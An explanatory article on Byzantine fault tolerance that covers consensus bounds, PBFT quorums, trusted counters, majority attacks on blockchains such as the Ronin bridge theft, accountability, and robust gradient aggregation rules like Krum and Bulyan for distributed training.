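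Blockchains use *external validity*, which requires the chosen value to pass a test that anyone can carry out, such as checking that the owner of some money signed the transaction that spends it. Civit and colleagues explain that strong validity would rarely apply there, because the nodes assemble their own blocks of transactions and seldom propose identical ones. Knowing who signed a payment does much to show whether it is legitimate, but no comparable test can show that a temperature is correct.

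### When messages can be late

Dolev and Strong's protocol needs a *synchronous* network, which has a known limit on how long messages take. Without that limit, A's warning could reach B after B has decided, and the two could disagree. Roughgarden considers the assumption of synchrony "completely unreasonable" for the internet if designers have to worry about outages and denial-of-service attacks.

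A more realistic model is *partial synchrony*, in which delays can be arbitrarily long until some unknown moment and stay within a limit after that. Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer proved in 1988 that this uncertainty brings back the two-thirds requirement, even with signatures. The proof, explained in a post on Decentralized Thoughts, supposes that n is at most 3f and divides the nodes into groups A, B and C of at most f each.

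- If C has crashed, and A and B start with 1, then A and B must decide 1 without ever hearing from C.
- If A has crashed, and B and C start with 0, then B and C must decide 0 without ever hearing from A.
- Now suppose that no group has crashed, but B is faulty and messages between A and C are very slow. A starts with 1 and C with 0. B behaves towards A as if it had started with 1, and towards C as if it had started with 0.

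The nodes in A can't distinguish the last case from a crash of C, so they decide 1. The nodes in C can't distinguish it from a crash of A, so they decide 0. B signs both versions with its own keys, so it doesn't need to forge any signatures. A and C could expose B by comparing what they received, but their messages to each other arrive only after both have decided. They can't wait for those messages, because a group that had really crashed would never send any.

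Suppose six sensors report to a server over an unreliable network, and up to two may be faulty. Since two sensors might have crashed, the server has to be able to act on four reports. But the two missing sensors may be healthy and slow, and two of the four that did report may be faulty. If the four reports are 10, 10, 20 and 20, the server can't tell which value came from the healthy sensors. With seven sensors, it can wait for five reports, and at least three of those, a majority, come from healthy sensors.

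Tolerating crash faults under the same delays requires only a healthy majority. The proof relies on B giving A and C different accounts, and a node that can only crash never does that. A majority is still necessary. If half of the nodes may crash and a network failure separates the two halves, each half has to carry on as if the other had crashed, and the two may decide on different values. If the designers allow for fewer than half of the nodes crashing, at most one side of any split is large enough to continue.

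In a synchronous network, a node that stays silent past the time limit must have crashed. The others can safely go on without it, so one healthy node is enough.

Fischer, Lynch and Paterson (1982) showed in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* that if delays have no limit, not even an eventual one, every protocol has some possible run that never ends, even if only one node is faulty. Randomised protocols still have such runs, but can finish after a small number of rounds on average.

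This table, which draws on a summary by Decentralized Thoughts, shows how many faulty nodes a system can tolerate.

| Message delays | Crash faults | Byzantine faults, no signatures | Byzantine faults, signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always within a known limit | Fewer than n | Fewer than n/3 | Broadcast: fewer than n. Input agreement: fewer than n/2 |
| Eventually within a limit | Fewer than n/2 | Fewer than n/3 | Fewer than n/3 |
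| No limit (randomised protocols) | Fewer than n/2 | Fewer than n/3 | Fewer than n/3 |

Omission faults complicate the first row. A node that loses some of its messages still follows its program and reaches a decision, which somebody may then use. The system can tolerate any number of these faults below n if only the healthy nodes' decisions matter, but it must have fewer than n/2 if the faulty nodes' decisions have to match the healthy ones.

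### Clients who only read the result

Even when Dolev and Strong's protocol keeps all the healthy nodes in agreement, someone outside the system may not be able to tell what they decided. Roughgarden gives the example of a user who asks every node for an account balance. If half of the nodes are healthy and the other half all report the same made-up balance, the user can't tell which balance is correct.

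*Consensus Under Adversary Majority Done Right*, a 2025 Financial Cryptography conference paper by Sridhar, Tas and colleagues, separates the *validators*, which run the protocol, from the *clients*, which need its output. A client might be a shop that waits for a payment to appear in the log of confirmed transactions before shipping the goods. According to the paper, this distinction explains much of the apparent conflict between blockchains that fail when 50% of the nodes are faulty and Dolev and Strong's protocol, which survives 99%. Their original setting had no clients, so only the validators had to learn the result.

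The paper measures two kinds of tolerance. *Safety* means that healthy clients never output conflicting logs, and *liveness* means that every new transaction soon appears in their logs. t_S is the largest share of faulty validators at which a protocol stays safe, and t_L is the largest share at which it stays live. Either property is easy to achieve alone, because a client that never outputs anything is always safe, and one that outputs every transaction it receives, in any order, is always live.

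By Theorem 1, no protocol can achieve t_L + t_S ≥ 1 when clients listen to validators but never send messages, even with signatures, a synchronous network and clients that are always online.

To illustrate the proof with numbers, suppose that a protocol with 100 validators stayed live with 40 of them faulty and safe with 60 faulty, so that the two shares add up to one. We divide the validators into a group of 60 and a group of 40. A customer signs two payments with the same coin, one to a bookshop and one to a bakery.

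1. First let the 60 be healthy and receive only the payment to the bookshop. The 40 are faulty. They ignore the 60, and towards the bookshop they act like healthy validators that have received no payment and can't reach the others. The protocol is live with 40 faults, so the bookshop sees its payment confirmed.
2. Repeat this with the bakery and the payment to the bakery. The bakery sees its payment confirmed.
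3. Now let the 60 be faulty and the 40 healthy. The 60 ignore the 40 and simulate both earlier runs, showing the first to the bookshop and the second to the bakery. The 40 have received no payment and can't reach the others, so they behave exactly as the faulty 40 pretended to.

Each shop receives the same messages as before and confirms its payment. Both ship their goods, although the customer had only one coin. Just 60 faulty validators are enough to make the clients' logs conflict, which contradicts the assumption that the protocol was safe.

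Sridhar and colleagues call this a *split-brain* attack. Within the limit, designers can trade one kind of tolerance for the other by changing how many signatures a transaction needs. If it needs 75 out of 100, the system can stay live with up to 25 faulty validators, because the other 75 can still sign. It can stay safe with up to 74, because at least one of the 75 signatures must come from a healthy validator, and in a synchronous network one healthy validator can alert all the others. If a transaction needs 51 signatures, the system can stay live with up to 49 faulty validators and safe with up to 50.

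The attack works only because the shops never talk to each other. If clients pass on the validators' signed messages, each shop can learn about the other's payment. The table shows what is possible in a synchronous network whose validators are always online.

| Clients | Only listen | Also pass messages on |
|---|---|---|
| Sometimes offline | t_L + t_S must be below 1 | t_L and t_S can't both be 1/2 or more |
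| Always online | t_L + t_S must be below 1 | Both can be anything below 1 |

Clients that are always online and relay messages can follow the same rules as the validators in Dolev and Strong's protocol, so they get the same 99% fault tolerance. A client that joins late may receive two conflicting histories at once and can't tell which one the other clients saw in time.

Such clients can still avoid confirming conflicting payments. In the paper's "freezing" protocol, a client that receives a properly certified log passes it on, waits for the longest possible message delay, and adopts the log only if no conflicting one has arrived. The bookshop and the bakery would each discover the other payment before shipping anything. The protocol keeps clients safe no matter how many validators are faulty, but a faulty majority can stop clients from ever confirming new transactions.

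All of this assumes a synchronous network. Under partial synchrony, the type of client does not change which combinations of safety and liveness are achievable, which may be why clients received little attention in earlier research.

Sridhar and colleagues write about blockchains, but a server that only reads its workers' reports during a training run is in a similar position to a client that only listens. A faulty majority of workers can send it any reports that a healthy majority might have sent. The theorem doesn't carry over directly, because it concerns two clients with conflicting logs, while the danger for a single server is that it computes a wrong result.

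That makes the server's problem harder than the shops'. The shops need to find out whether the validators signed two conflicting histories, which they can do by exchanging messages. If the server and all the workers exchanged signed messages in the same way, they could catch a worker that sent different reports to different recipients, but not one that sent everybody the same false report.

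## How do replicated services use the limit, and what happens to them beyond it?

Each node in a replicated service runs a complete copy of the service, which might hold bank accounts, files or a list of payments. A client that sends a request receives replies from several copies. All healthy nodes should give exactly the same answer, unlike healthy sensors or training workers, which can disagree a little.

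The standard way to build a replicated service is *state machine replication*. A state machine here is a program whose outputs depend only on the requests it has processed and their order. If several copies start in the same state and process the same requests in the same order, they produce the same outputs. Schneider, in *Implementing Fault-Tolerant Services Using the State Machine Approach*, divides their coordination into two requirements: every healthy copy must receive every request, and all healthy copies must process the requests in the same order.

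Copies of a service can disagree even when none of them is faulty, if they process requests in different orders. Suppose an account holds 1,000 euros and two requests arrive, one to deposit 100 euros and one to add 5% interest. A copy that processes the deposit first ends up with 1,155 euros, and a copy that adds the interest first ends up with 1,150.

A program that reads a thermometer directly is not a state machine, because its output depends on when it runs. Schneider's solution is to have a client take the reading and submit it as a request. All healthy copies then react to the reading in the same way, even if a broken thermometer gave the wrong number.

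### How many replies a client needs

A majority vote on the outputs needs 2f + 1 copies, as masking does in general. If a broken copy can only stop, f + 1 are enough, because every output that arrives is correct and at least one copy is still running.

In the protocol from *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Castro and Liskov, 1999), a client accepts a result as soon as f + 1 different copies have sent it, without waiting for the remaining replies. At most f of those copies are faulty, so at least one is healthy, and the matching replies all contain that copy's result. With f = 2, the client needs three matching replies and doesn't have to find out which came from a healthy copy.

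If three copies are faulty in a system designed to tolerate two, they can send the client three matching replies with an invented account balance. The client accepts it, perhaps before any healthy copy has answered. Li and Mazières point out in *Beyond One-third Faulty Replicas in Byzantine Fault Tolerant Systems* that traditional protocols guarantee nothing beyond f faults, and that malicious copies can then make clients accept arbitrary results.

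### How the copies agree on an order

Castro and Liskov's protocol, usually called PBFT, made this kind of replication fast enough for ordinary use. Their replicated file service was only 3% slower than a standard unreplicated one. Earlier designs were too slow, or were correct only if messages arrived on time, so an attacker could break them by delaying messages.

One copy acts as leader and numbers each request. A faulty leader might give the number 8 to different requests in its messages to different copies, so the copies check with each other before they act.

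1. The leader sends the numbered request to all the other copies.
2. Each copy that accepts the number announces this to everyone. Under any one leader, a healthy copy accepts only one request for each number.
3. A copy that has matching messages from 2f + 1 copies, including the leader and itself, sends everyone a second vote, to commit.
4. A copy that has 2f + 1 matching commit votes carries out the request, once it has carried out all those with lower numbers, and replies to the client.

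PBFT runs on 3f + 1 copies, the minimum when messages can be late. The 2f + 1 copies whose votes match are a *quorum*. A quorum can't be larger because the other f copies may never answer.

Two quorums of size q among n copies share at least 2q − n members. With four copies and f = 1, the quorum is three and the overlap is at least two. If only one copy is faulty, at least one of those two is healthy and won't vote for two different requests with the same number, so the copies can't confirm both.

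Now suppose two of the four copies, A and B, are faulty, and A is the leader. A tells C that request 8 pays the money in an account to Ann, and tells D that it pays the same money to Ben. A and B both vote for Ann in messages to C and for Ben in messages to D. C counts three votes for Ann (A, B and its own), and D counts three for Ben. A and B split their commit votes the same way. D may also receive C's vote for Ann, but one faulty copy could send a single contrary vote, so D goes ahead. Ann then gets matching replies from A, B and C, and Ben gets them from A, B and D, although each needed only two.

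| Copies | Faults the design tolerates (f) | Quorum | Smallest overlap of two quorums |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 7 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| 10 | 3 | 7 | 4 |
| 100 | 33 | 67 | 34 |

The overlap is always f + 1, so one fault more than the limit is enough to fill it. In a system of 100 copies, 34 faulty ones can get two contradictory results confirmed by splitting the 66 healthy copies into two groups of 33, even though the healthy copies outnumber the faulty ones almost two to one.

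The second round of votes preserves the order of requests when the copies replace a leader that seems to have failed. By the time any healthy copy carries out a request, at least f + 1 healthy copies have recorded a quorum for it. A new leader must collect reports from 2f + 1 copies before it can propose anything. Because there are only 3f + 1 copies in total, at least one of those reports comes from a healthy copy that recorded the quorum, and that report prevents the new leader from giving that request's number to another request.

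Replication does not check whether a request is sensible. Castro and Liskov note that a faulty client with permission to write to a shared file can fill it with garbage, and all the healthy copies will then store the same garbage.

### Hardware that prevents contradictions

Paxos and Raft, the main protocols for services whose nodes are assumed to fail only by crashing, need just 2f + 1 copies to tolerate f crashes. With three copies, two votes make a quorum. *CFT-Forensics* (2023) warns that a single Byzantine node can make such a system confirm conflicting results. *Efficient Byzantine Fault Tolerance using Trusted Execution Environment* (2021) describes how this happens with a faulty leader A and two healthy copies B and C. A sends B and C different proposals and votes for both. B and C each count two votes out of three, A's and their own, and carry out different requests.

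A small tamperproof component in each machine can prevent this. *Efficient Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, by Veronese, Correia and colleagues, uses a counter that gives each message the next whole number and a certificate that other machines can check. The counter never reuses or skips a number, even if an attacker controls the rest of the machine.

Suppose A's counter gives number 8 to the proposal for B. The proposal for C must then get number 9 or higher, and C won't process it until it has received message 8. If A sends C message 8, C learns about the first proposal and has proof that A contradicted itself. If A withholds message 8, C stops processing A's messages. Either way, C doesn't carry out the second proposal in place of the first.

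Bessani, Correia and colleagues (2023), in *Vivisecting the Dissection*, distinguish this method, which detects contradictions, from one that prevents them. In the second method, the trusted component ties each certificate to a particular step of the protocol and issues only one per step. The other copies can then check each message without the sender's whole history, but the trusted component is more complicated because it has to contain some of the protocol's rules.

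With either method, 2f + 1 copies are enough. Two quorums of f + 1 may share only one copy, and that copy may be faulty, but it can no longer vote for both sides. *uBFT* (2022) adds two conditions. A node must be able to pass on proof of who sent a message, as digital signatures allow, and the trusted component may fail only by crashing. According to *Making Speculative BFT Resilient* (2019), a trusted component can't raise a system's fault tolerance unless more than two thirds of the nodes have one.

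Like a signature, though, the certificate doesn't guarantee that a message is true. Veronese and colleagues acknowledge that a faulty server can still stay silent or send corrupted messages. If two of three copies are faulty, both can attach valid certificates to the same invented balance, and the client will accept it. The service therefore still needs a majority of healthy copies, though the hardware means it no longer needs two thirds.

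It also adds a new way to fail. If an attacker makes A's counter issue number 8 twice, A alone can make B and C disagree, even though the system is meant to survive any single faulty machine. Veronese and colleagues consider this a disadvantage only where an attacker has physical access to a machine, provided the component is robust. They kept theirs very simple to make it robust.

Researchers disagree about whether saving f copies is worth it. Gupta and colleagues objected in 2023 that a quorum of f + 1 may contain only one healthy copy. If the faulty copies stay silent, the client may never get the f + 1 matching replies it needs, even though the service has carried out its request. Bessani and colleagues reply that some versions of PBFT have the same problem. They say it arises whenever a protocol doesn't ensure that every healthy copy processes every request, and that designers can fix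 it without adding copies. Their reply seems stronger, since the objection is about clients left waiting for an answer, not clients receiving a wrong one.

### Majorities of computing power

Bitcoin and similar blockchains require a large amount of computation, called *proof of work*. Nodes called miners look for a number that gives a new block of transactions a rare mathematical property, and they can find one only by trial and error. Each block refers to the one before it, and the other nodes follow whichever valid chain took the most work to build. Healthy miners therefore need to hold most of the computing power.

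An attacker with most of a blockchain's mining power can reverse a payment. The attacker sends coins to an exchange while secretly building a second branch of the chain in which the same coins go somewhere else. Once the exchange has paid out, the attacker publishes this branch. It contains more work, so all the healthy nodes switch to it, and the original payment disappears.

Let q be the attacker's share of the computing power, and suppose the secret branch is z blocks behind. If q is below one half, the probability that the branch ever catches up is (q/(1 − q))^z. An attacker with 30% of the power who is six blocks behind has about a 0.6% chance, and each further block lowers it. This is why exchanges wait for several blocks before they credit a deposit. If q is one half or more, the branch is certain to catch up eventually, and waiting only makes the attack take longer.

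On 31 July and 1 August 2020, an attacker replaced 3,693 blocks of the Ethereum Classic blockchain, about half a day of transactions. The analytics firm Bitquery calculated that the attacker had spent 807,260 coins (worth about $5.6 million) twice, after renting the necessary computing power for about $192,000. Developers at first suspected that a large miner had lost its internet connection, kept mining alone and then reconnected, which would also have produced a long branch that suddenly replaced the public one.

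An attacker with a majority of the computing power still can't spend other people's coins, because that takes the owners' signatures, and healthy nodes reject any block containing an invalid payment, however much work went into it. The attacker could only spend their own coins twice, at the expense of whoever accepted them the first time.

### Five keys out of nine

The damage can be much greater when the nodes' signatures are enough to move money. Ronin is a blockchain for the online game Axie Infinity, and a "bridge" connects it to the larger Ethereum blockchain. The bridge held players' deposits on Ethereum and released them when five of Ronin's nine validators signed a withdrawal.

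On 23 March 2022, an attacker used five stolen validator keys to withdraw 173,600 ether and 25.5 million USDC, a digital currency pegged to the dollar, in two transactions. Fortune (2022) put the total at around $622 million.

Sky Mavis, the company behind the game, ran four of the nine validators. According to Ronin's *Back to Building*, the attacker got into the company's systems through a targeted phishing message to one employee, and from there reached all four. The attacker still needed a fifth signature. In November 2021 the Axie DAO, a separate organisation that ran another validator, had allowed Sky Mavis to sign transactions on its behalf to help with a surge in users. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody revoked the permission, so the same break-in also gave the attacker the fifth signature.

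The bridge couldn't distinguish the forged withdrawals from legitimate ones. Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022) confirms that their signatures matched those of the five validators. It made no difference whether the other four were healthy, because the bridge didn't need their approval. Ronin had no system for tracking large outflows and discovered the theft on 29 March, six days after it happened, after a user complained that they couldn't withdraw 5,000 ether.

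Sky Mavis originally set the threshold at five because some validators were lagging behind the chain. After the theft, it raised the threshold to eight. A thief would then need eight keys, but two offline validators could block every withdrawal.

### Proving who signed both versions

When too many faulty copies make a system confirm two conflicting results, the signatures on those results can be evidence against the faulty copies. In the four-copy example, C holds votes for Ann signed by A, B and C, and D holds votes for Ben signed by A, B and D. Anyone who compares the two sets can see that A and B signed votes for both candidates. This proves that A and B are faulty, however many copies are healthy, because a healthy copy would never sign both.

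A protocol with this property is *accountable*. In *BFT Protocol Forensics*, Sheng, Wang and colleagues (2020) worked out how many culprits various protocols can expose. In a version of PBFT where the copies sign every message, two conflicting results yield proof against at least f + 1 copies if at most 2f are faulty. With 100 copies, the proof identifies at least 34 culprits if at most 66 copies are faulty.

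The evidence is harder to find if the copies changed leaders between the two results. A and B might sign commit votes for Ann under one leader, then omit those votes from the signed reports that the next leader requests. The new leader can then propose Ben, and D has no grounds to reject the proposal. The proof consists of the old votes and the new reports, and a single healthy copy that kept the new leader's message can supply it.

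With 2f + 1 faulty copies, this evidence can disappear, because the faulty copies form a quorum on their own. They can change leaders without involving the healthy copies, then show them only the final votes. Voting for Ann under one leader and for Ben under a later one doesn't prove that a copy is faulty, because a healthy copy may change its vote for legitimate reasons.

To save time, Castro and Liskov's original design often used message authentication codes instead of signatures. The sender and receiver share the secret key for such a code, so either could have produced it, and a third party can't tell which of them did. Sheng and colleagues show that this version of PBFT can't expose any culprits, although it is just as safe as the signed version while at most f copies are faulty. They also prove that in protocols that run on 2f + 1 copies and depend on messages arriving on time, nobody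 can expose more than one culprit, even with the records of every healthy copy.

Replicated services have another advantage over sensors because their results can be recomputed, while a past temperature can't be measured again. If a copy signs a false account balance, anyone with the agreed list of requests can rerun the program and show that the balance is wrong.

### Starting again

Validators that are proven to have broken the rules can be removed, and the protocol can then continue. Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden (2025), in *Beyond Optimal Fault-Tolerance*, designed a procedure that does this automatically and can be added to any accountable protocol. Suppose 90 validators run a protocol that is secure while fewer than a third of them are faulty.

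- If 49 are faulty, they can cause one conflict, which exposes at least 30 of them. After their removal, at most 19 of the remaining 60 are faulty. That is fewer than a third, so a second conflict is impossible.
- If 59 are faulty, removing 30 leaves 29 faulty validators out of 60. The healthy ones are still a majority and can agree on how to restart, but the faulty ones can cause a second conflict. This exposes another 20 and leaves only 9 out of 40, too few for a third.

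Attackers who control fewer than five ninths of the validators can cause at most one conflict, and those who control fewer than two thirds can cause at most two. Each restart may cancel payments that some users thought were final. Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden prove that no protocol can limit how far back these cancellations reach unless messages around the time of the attack arrive within some known delay, which can be much longer than the network's usual delay. If this delay is one day, their procedure cancels only payments confirmed in the previous two days.

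*Better Safe than Sorry* (Sridhar, Zindros and Tse, 2023) deals with even larger faulty majorities, up to 99%, by temporarily giving up progress. It starts from the "freezing" protocol, in which clients stop when they see two conflicting logs. This keeps them safe but gives them no way to restart. Suppose Alice confirmed a payment just before she froze, while Bob froze just before confirming it. If Eve then claims to have confirmed a different payment, Bob can't tell whether she or Alice is lying. Asking all the other clients doesn't help, because Eve can pose as any number of them.

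The solution is to make clients wait longer than validators. A validator "bookmarks" a log if no conflict appears within one maximum message delay, while a client waits for three before confirming it. During the first delay, the client's copy of the log reaches every healthy validator, and during the second, the validators wait for conflicts. If a healthy validator sees a conflict, its warning reaches the client during the third. So by the time Alice confirms a payment, every healthy validator has bookmarked it.

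To restart, the validators share their bookmarks and continue from the longest log that a majority of them support. This preserves every confirmed payment, but only if most of the validators taking part are healthy again. People outside the protocol have to remove enough of the faulty ones and announce which validators remain, and the protocol accepts that list without checking it. Messages must also arrive on time throughout. If they are late while the faulty validators are in control, two clients can still confirm conflicting payments.

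Neither method would have stopped the Ronin theft, because both react to conflicting results. The thief used the five stolen keys to sign two withdrawals, and no validator signed anything that contradicted them. The signatures showed that the keys belonged to Sky Mavis and the Axie DAO, but not who had stolen them. The FBI attributed the theft to the Lazarus Group, a hacking group based in North Korea.

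## How does distributed training rely on a healthy majority?

The copies of a replicated service all do the same work, so the healthy ones give identical answers. Training a machine-learning model on many computers, or *workers*, can't work that way, because there would be little point in using more than one worker if they all had to process the same data. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* points out that if each worker processes different data, the others can vote on its result but can't check that it came from real data. The system therefore needs an aggregation rule to combine results that differ even when every worker is healthy.

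### One round of training

A model's *parameters* are the numbers that determine its output, and there may be billions of them. A *loss* function measures how badly the model performs on some data. The *gradient* gives, for each parameter, the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter increases. Moving the parameters a small step in the direction opposite to the gradient lowers the loss.

In the usual arrangement, a server keeps the parameters and n workers hold the data. Each round has four steps.

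1. The server sends the current parameters to all the workers.
2. Each healthy worker computes the gradient on its own data, usually on a small random sample called a *mini-batch*, and sends it back. A faulty worker may send any list of numbers of the right length.
3. The server combines the n gradients into one with an aggregation rule.
4. The server multiplies the result by a small number, the *learning rate*, and subtracts it from the parameters.

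The server updates the parameters x to x − γF(V₁, …, Vₙ), where γ is the learning rate, F is the aggregation rule and V₁ to Vₙ are the reports. Most research assumes the server itself is reliable, since its operators could replicate it like any other service.

If F is a plain average, one faulty worker can set the result to any value, just as one faulty sensor can set the mean temperature. The worker can do this for every parameter at once, so it controls the direction and length of every step.

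Suppose two of seven workers are faulty. For one parameter, the healthy ones report 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, and the faulty ones report 167.5 and 1,000. The mean of all seven values is 167.5. In 2017 and 2018, researchers adapted most of the standard alternatives to the mean for use in distributed training.

### Median and trimmed mean

The simplest rules treat each parameter separately. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, analysed two of them:

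- The *coordinate-wise median* is the list of the medians for each parameter.
- The *coordinate-wise trimmed mean* deletes the f largest and f smallest values for each parameter and averages the remaining n − 2f.

Both rules return 1.1 in the example, and both need n to be at least 2f + 1. As with the sensors, a healthy majority keeps the median within the range of the healthy values.

Any faulty value that the trimmed mean keeps is harmless because it lies between two healthy values. The trimmed mean deletes the f largest and f smallest values, and at most f − 1 of the other workers are faulty, so each deleted group contains at least one healthy value. The method needs a healthy majority because it deletes 2f values in total, which would leave nothing to average if f were half of n.

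Yin and colleagues also worked out how much faulty workers reduce accuracy when all workers draw their data from the same source. Suppose each of n workers holds s data points and a share α of the workers is faulty. For bowl-shaped loss functions, no method can bring the error in the parameters below the order of α/√s + 1/√(sn). The trimmed mean reaches this limit, and so does the median if each worker has at least about as many data points as there are workers.

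With 100 workers, 10% of them faulty, and 10,000 data points per worker, both terms are 0.001. Adding more workers with the same share of faults shrinks only the second term, which is the ordinary error from limited data. Reducing the first term, the error from the faults, requires more data per worker.

### Rules that compare whole gradients

The *geometric median* is the point with the smallest total distance to all the reports. It is where a knot joining n strings would come to rest if each string pulled it towards a different report with the same force, however far away that report was. If the knot were far from the healthy reports, at least n − f strings would pull it back in nearly the same direction, and at most f could pull the other way. The pull towards the healthy reports is stronger if n − f is greater than f, so this rule also needs n ≥ 2f + 1. The mean behaves like a knot held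 by springs, which pull harder the farther they stretch. No formula gives the geometric median exactly, so servers approximate it.

The server can use the majority more directly by averaging the n − f reports that lie closest together. *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault, 2018) calls this rule Brute. With a healthy majority, any group of n − f reports includes at least one healthy report. The chosen group is at least as compact as the healthy group, so all its members are close to a healthy report. But the server has to check every possible group. With 57 workers and f = 27, there are about 1.4 × 10¹⁶ groups, so a single round would take more than five months at a billion checks per second.

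Two faulty workers can defeat the much quicker rule of choosing the report with the smallest sum of squared distances to all the others. This sum is always smallest at the mean. In the example, one faulty worker sends 1,000 to shift the mean, and the other sends 167.5, which is then the mean of all the reports, so the server chooses it.

*Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* introduced *Krum*, a rule that ignores the distant reports. The server scores each report by summing the squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours, three in this example, and chooses the report with the lowest score. The report of 167.5 scores about 83,000, while 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 tie at 0.06, so the server takes whichever of these came from the worker with the lowest number.

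Krum can still choose a faulty report, so the proof has to show that such a report would be close to the healthy ones. It requires n ≥ 2f + 3 and uses the majority in two places:

- At least one of the chosen report's n − f − 2 neighbours is healthy, so a report far from all the healthy ones has a high score.
- Each healthy report has f + 1 reports outside its neighbourhood, and at least one of them is healthy. Its neighbours, including any faulty ones, are therefore no farther away than some healthy report. This keeps its score low, and a faulty report has to match that score to be chosen.

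Krum uses only one worker's gradient and wastes the rest. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) reports that practitioners prefer *MultiKrum*, which averages the m gradients with the lowest scores.

### Bulyan

Distance is a poor way to identify faulty reports when a model has many parameters. Suppose it has a million parameters, and two healthy gradients typically differ by 0.01 in each. The distance between them is 0.01 × √1,000,000 = 10. A faulty report could match the healthy average in every parameter except one, be wrong by 10 in that one, and still be no farther away than a healthy report. El Mhamdi and colleagues tried this attack on an image classifier trained by 21 healthy and 18 faulty workers. With Krum, accuracy after 1,000 rounds was 33% lower than without the attack.

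Their solution, *Bulyan*, combines both kinds of rule.

1. The server applies a rule such as Krum, sets the chosen report aside, and repeats this with the remaining reports until it has selected n − 2f of them.
2. For each parameter, it finds the median of the selected values and averages the n − 4f values closest to it.

Bulyan requires n ≥ 4f + 3. The selection then contains at least 2f + 3 reports, at most f of them faulty, so the healthy majority keeps each parameter's median between healthy values. Because the server checks every parameter separately, a large error in a single parameter no longer gets through.

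Bulyan's disadvantage is that it discards 2f values twice. With 39 workers and f = 9, it selects 21 reports and averages only three values for each parameter. In tests with 30 healthy and 9 faulty workers, it was as accurate as a plain average of the healthy gradients.

| Rule | Condition | Most faults among 100 workers |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinate-wise median | n ≥ 2f + 1 | 49 |
| Trimmed mean | n ≥ 2f + 1 | 49 |
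| Geometric median | n ≥ 2f + 1 | 49 |
| Krum | n ≥ 2f + 3 | 48 |
| Bulyan | n ≥ 4f + 3 | 24 |

### One guarantee for many rules

Each of these rules originally came with its own proof and its own definition of success, which made them hard to compare. Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, proposed a common criterion. A rule F is *(f, κ)-robust* if, for any reports x₁ to xₙ and any set S of n − f workers,

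‖F(x₁, …, xₙ) − x̄_S‖² ≤ κ · (average of ‖xᵢ − x̄_S‖² over the workers i in S),

where x̄_S is the average report of the workers in S. If S is the set of healthy workers, the left side is the rule's squared error and the right side is κ times the spread of the healthy reports. The inequality must hold for every possible S because the server doesn't know which workers are healthy. In the example with seven workers, the healthy reports have a mean of 1.0 and a spread of 0.02. The median's squared error is 0.01, or half the spread.

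No rule can have a κ below f/(n − 2f), by an argument similar to the two-worlds argument. Suppose five of seven workers report 0 and two report 1, with f = 2. If the five are healthy, their spread is zero, so the rule must return exactly 0. But the healthy workers could also be the two that reported 1 and three of those that reported 0. Their mean is then 0.4 and their spread 0.24, so returning 0 gives a squared error of 0.16, which is two thirds of the spread and equals f/(n − 2f).

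The table shows the values of κ that Allouah and colleagues proved for 100 workers. Lower values are better. For Krum, they used a version that counts one more neighbour and works for any f below n/2.

| Rule | f = 1 | f = 10 | f = 40 | f = 49 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate-wise or geometric median | 4.1 | 5.1 | 36 | 2,601 |
| Krum | 6.1 | 6.8 | 18 | 153 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.06 | 0.84 | 36 | 3,749 |
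| Lower limit for any rule | 0.01 | 0.125 | 2 | 24.5 |

At f = 50, the formula for the lower limit divides by zero, and no finite κ exists. The guarantee is weak well before that point. The proved values are upper bounds, and researchers are still lowering them. Bareilles and colleagues lowered Krum's value for f = 10 to 6.6. They also gave the first proof that MultiKrum is robust, with a value of 2.6 when it averages 90 reports.

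A value of κ for a single round gives a guarantee for the whole training run. Let G² be an upper limit on the spread of the healthy workers' gradients when each worker uses all its data. Allouah and colleagues proved that after T rounds the server can choose parameters where the squared length of the healthy workers' average gradient is at most 4κG² plus a term that shrinks in proportion to 1/T. If all the healthy workers have the same data, G is zero and the average gradient approaches zero, as it would without faults. Otherwise an error remains however long training lasts, and differences between the workers' data can make it large.

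### Mixing the reports first

To reduce this error, Allouah and colleagues add a step called *nearest-neighbour mixing* before the aggregation rule. The server replaces each report with the average of its n − f nearest reports, counting the report itself. In the example, each healthy report becomes the average of the five healthy reports, which is 1.0, and the two faulty ones become about 34 and 234. Mixing lowers the median from 1.1 to 1.0.

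The majority matters here because each average includes at least n − 2f healthy reports. If the original rule is (f, κ)-robust, mixing gives it a coefficient of at most 8f(κ + 1)/(n − f). With 100 workers and f = 1, mixing improves the median's proved bound from 4.1 to 0.41. With f = 10, it slightly worsens the bound, from 5.1 to 5.4.

Mixing works better in practice than we would expect from these numbers. Allouah and colleagues trained a model to recognise handwritten digits with 17 workers whose data differed greatly. Four of the workers were faulty. Without faults, the model reached 98% accuracy. Here is the accuracy of each rule under the most damaging of five attacks.

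| Rule | Alone | After mixing |
|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10% | 70% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 19% | 75% |
| Trimmed mean | 27% | 79% |
| Geometric median | 58% | 75% |

For these numbers of workers and faults, the formula gives the median a worse coefficient with mixing than without. The proof covers the worst possible reports. Allouah and colleagues suspect that an average-case analysis would explain more of the improvement.

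### How noise helps an attacker

A gradient from a mini-batch is only an estimate, so healthy workers' reports would differ even if they all had the same data. Attackers can hide in this noise. Suppose the true gradient for some parameter is 0.05 and five healthy workers report −0.10, 0.00, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20. If two attackers send low values, such as −0.10, the median of the seven reports is 0.00, and the parameter doesn't change. The attackers can repeat this every round, and the bias adds up because it always points the same way, while the healthy workers' random errors tend to cancel out.

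The problem gets worse as training progresses, because the gradient shrinks near a minimum of the loss while the noise doesn't. The original proof for Krum applies only while the gradient is large compared with the noise. With 100 workers and f = 10, the gradient has to be about 21 times as long as the typical error in one worker's estimate. Larger mini-batches help, but the error falls only with the square root of their size.

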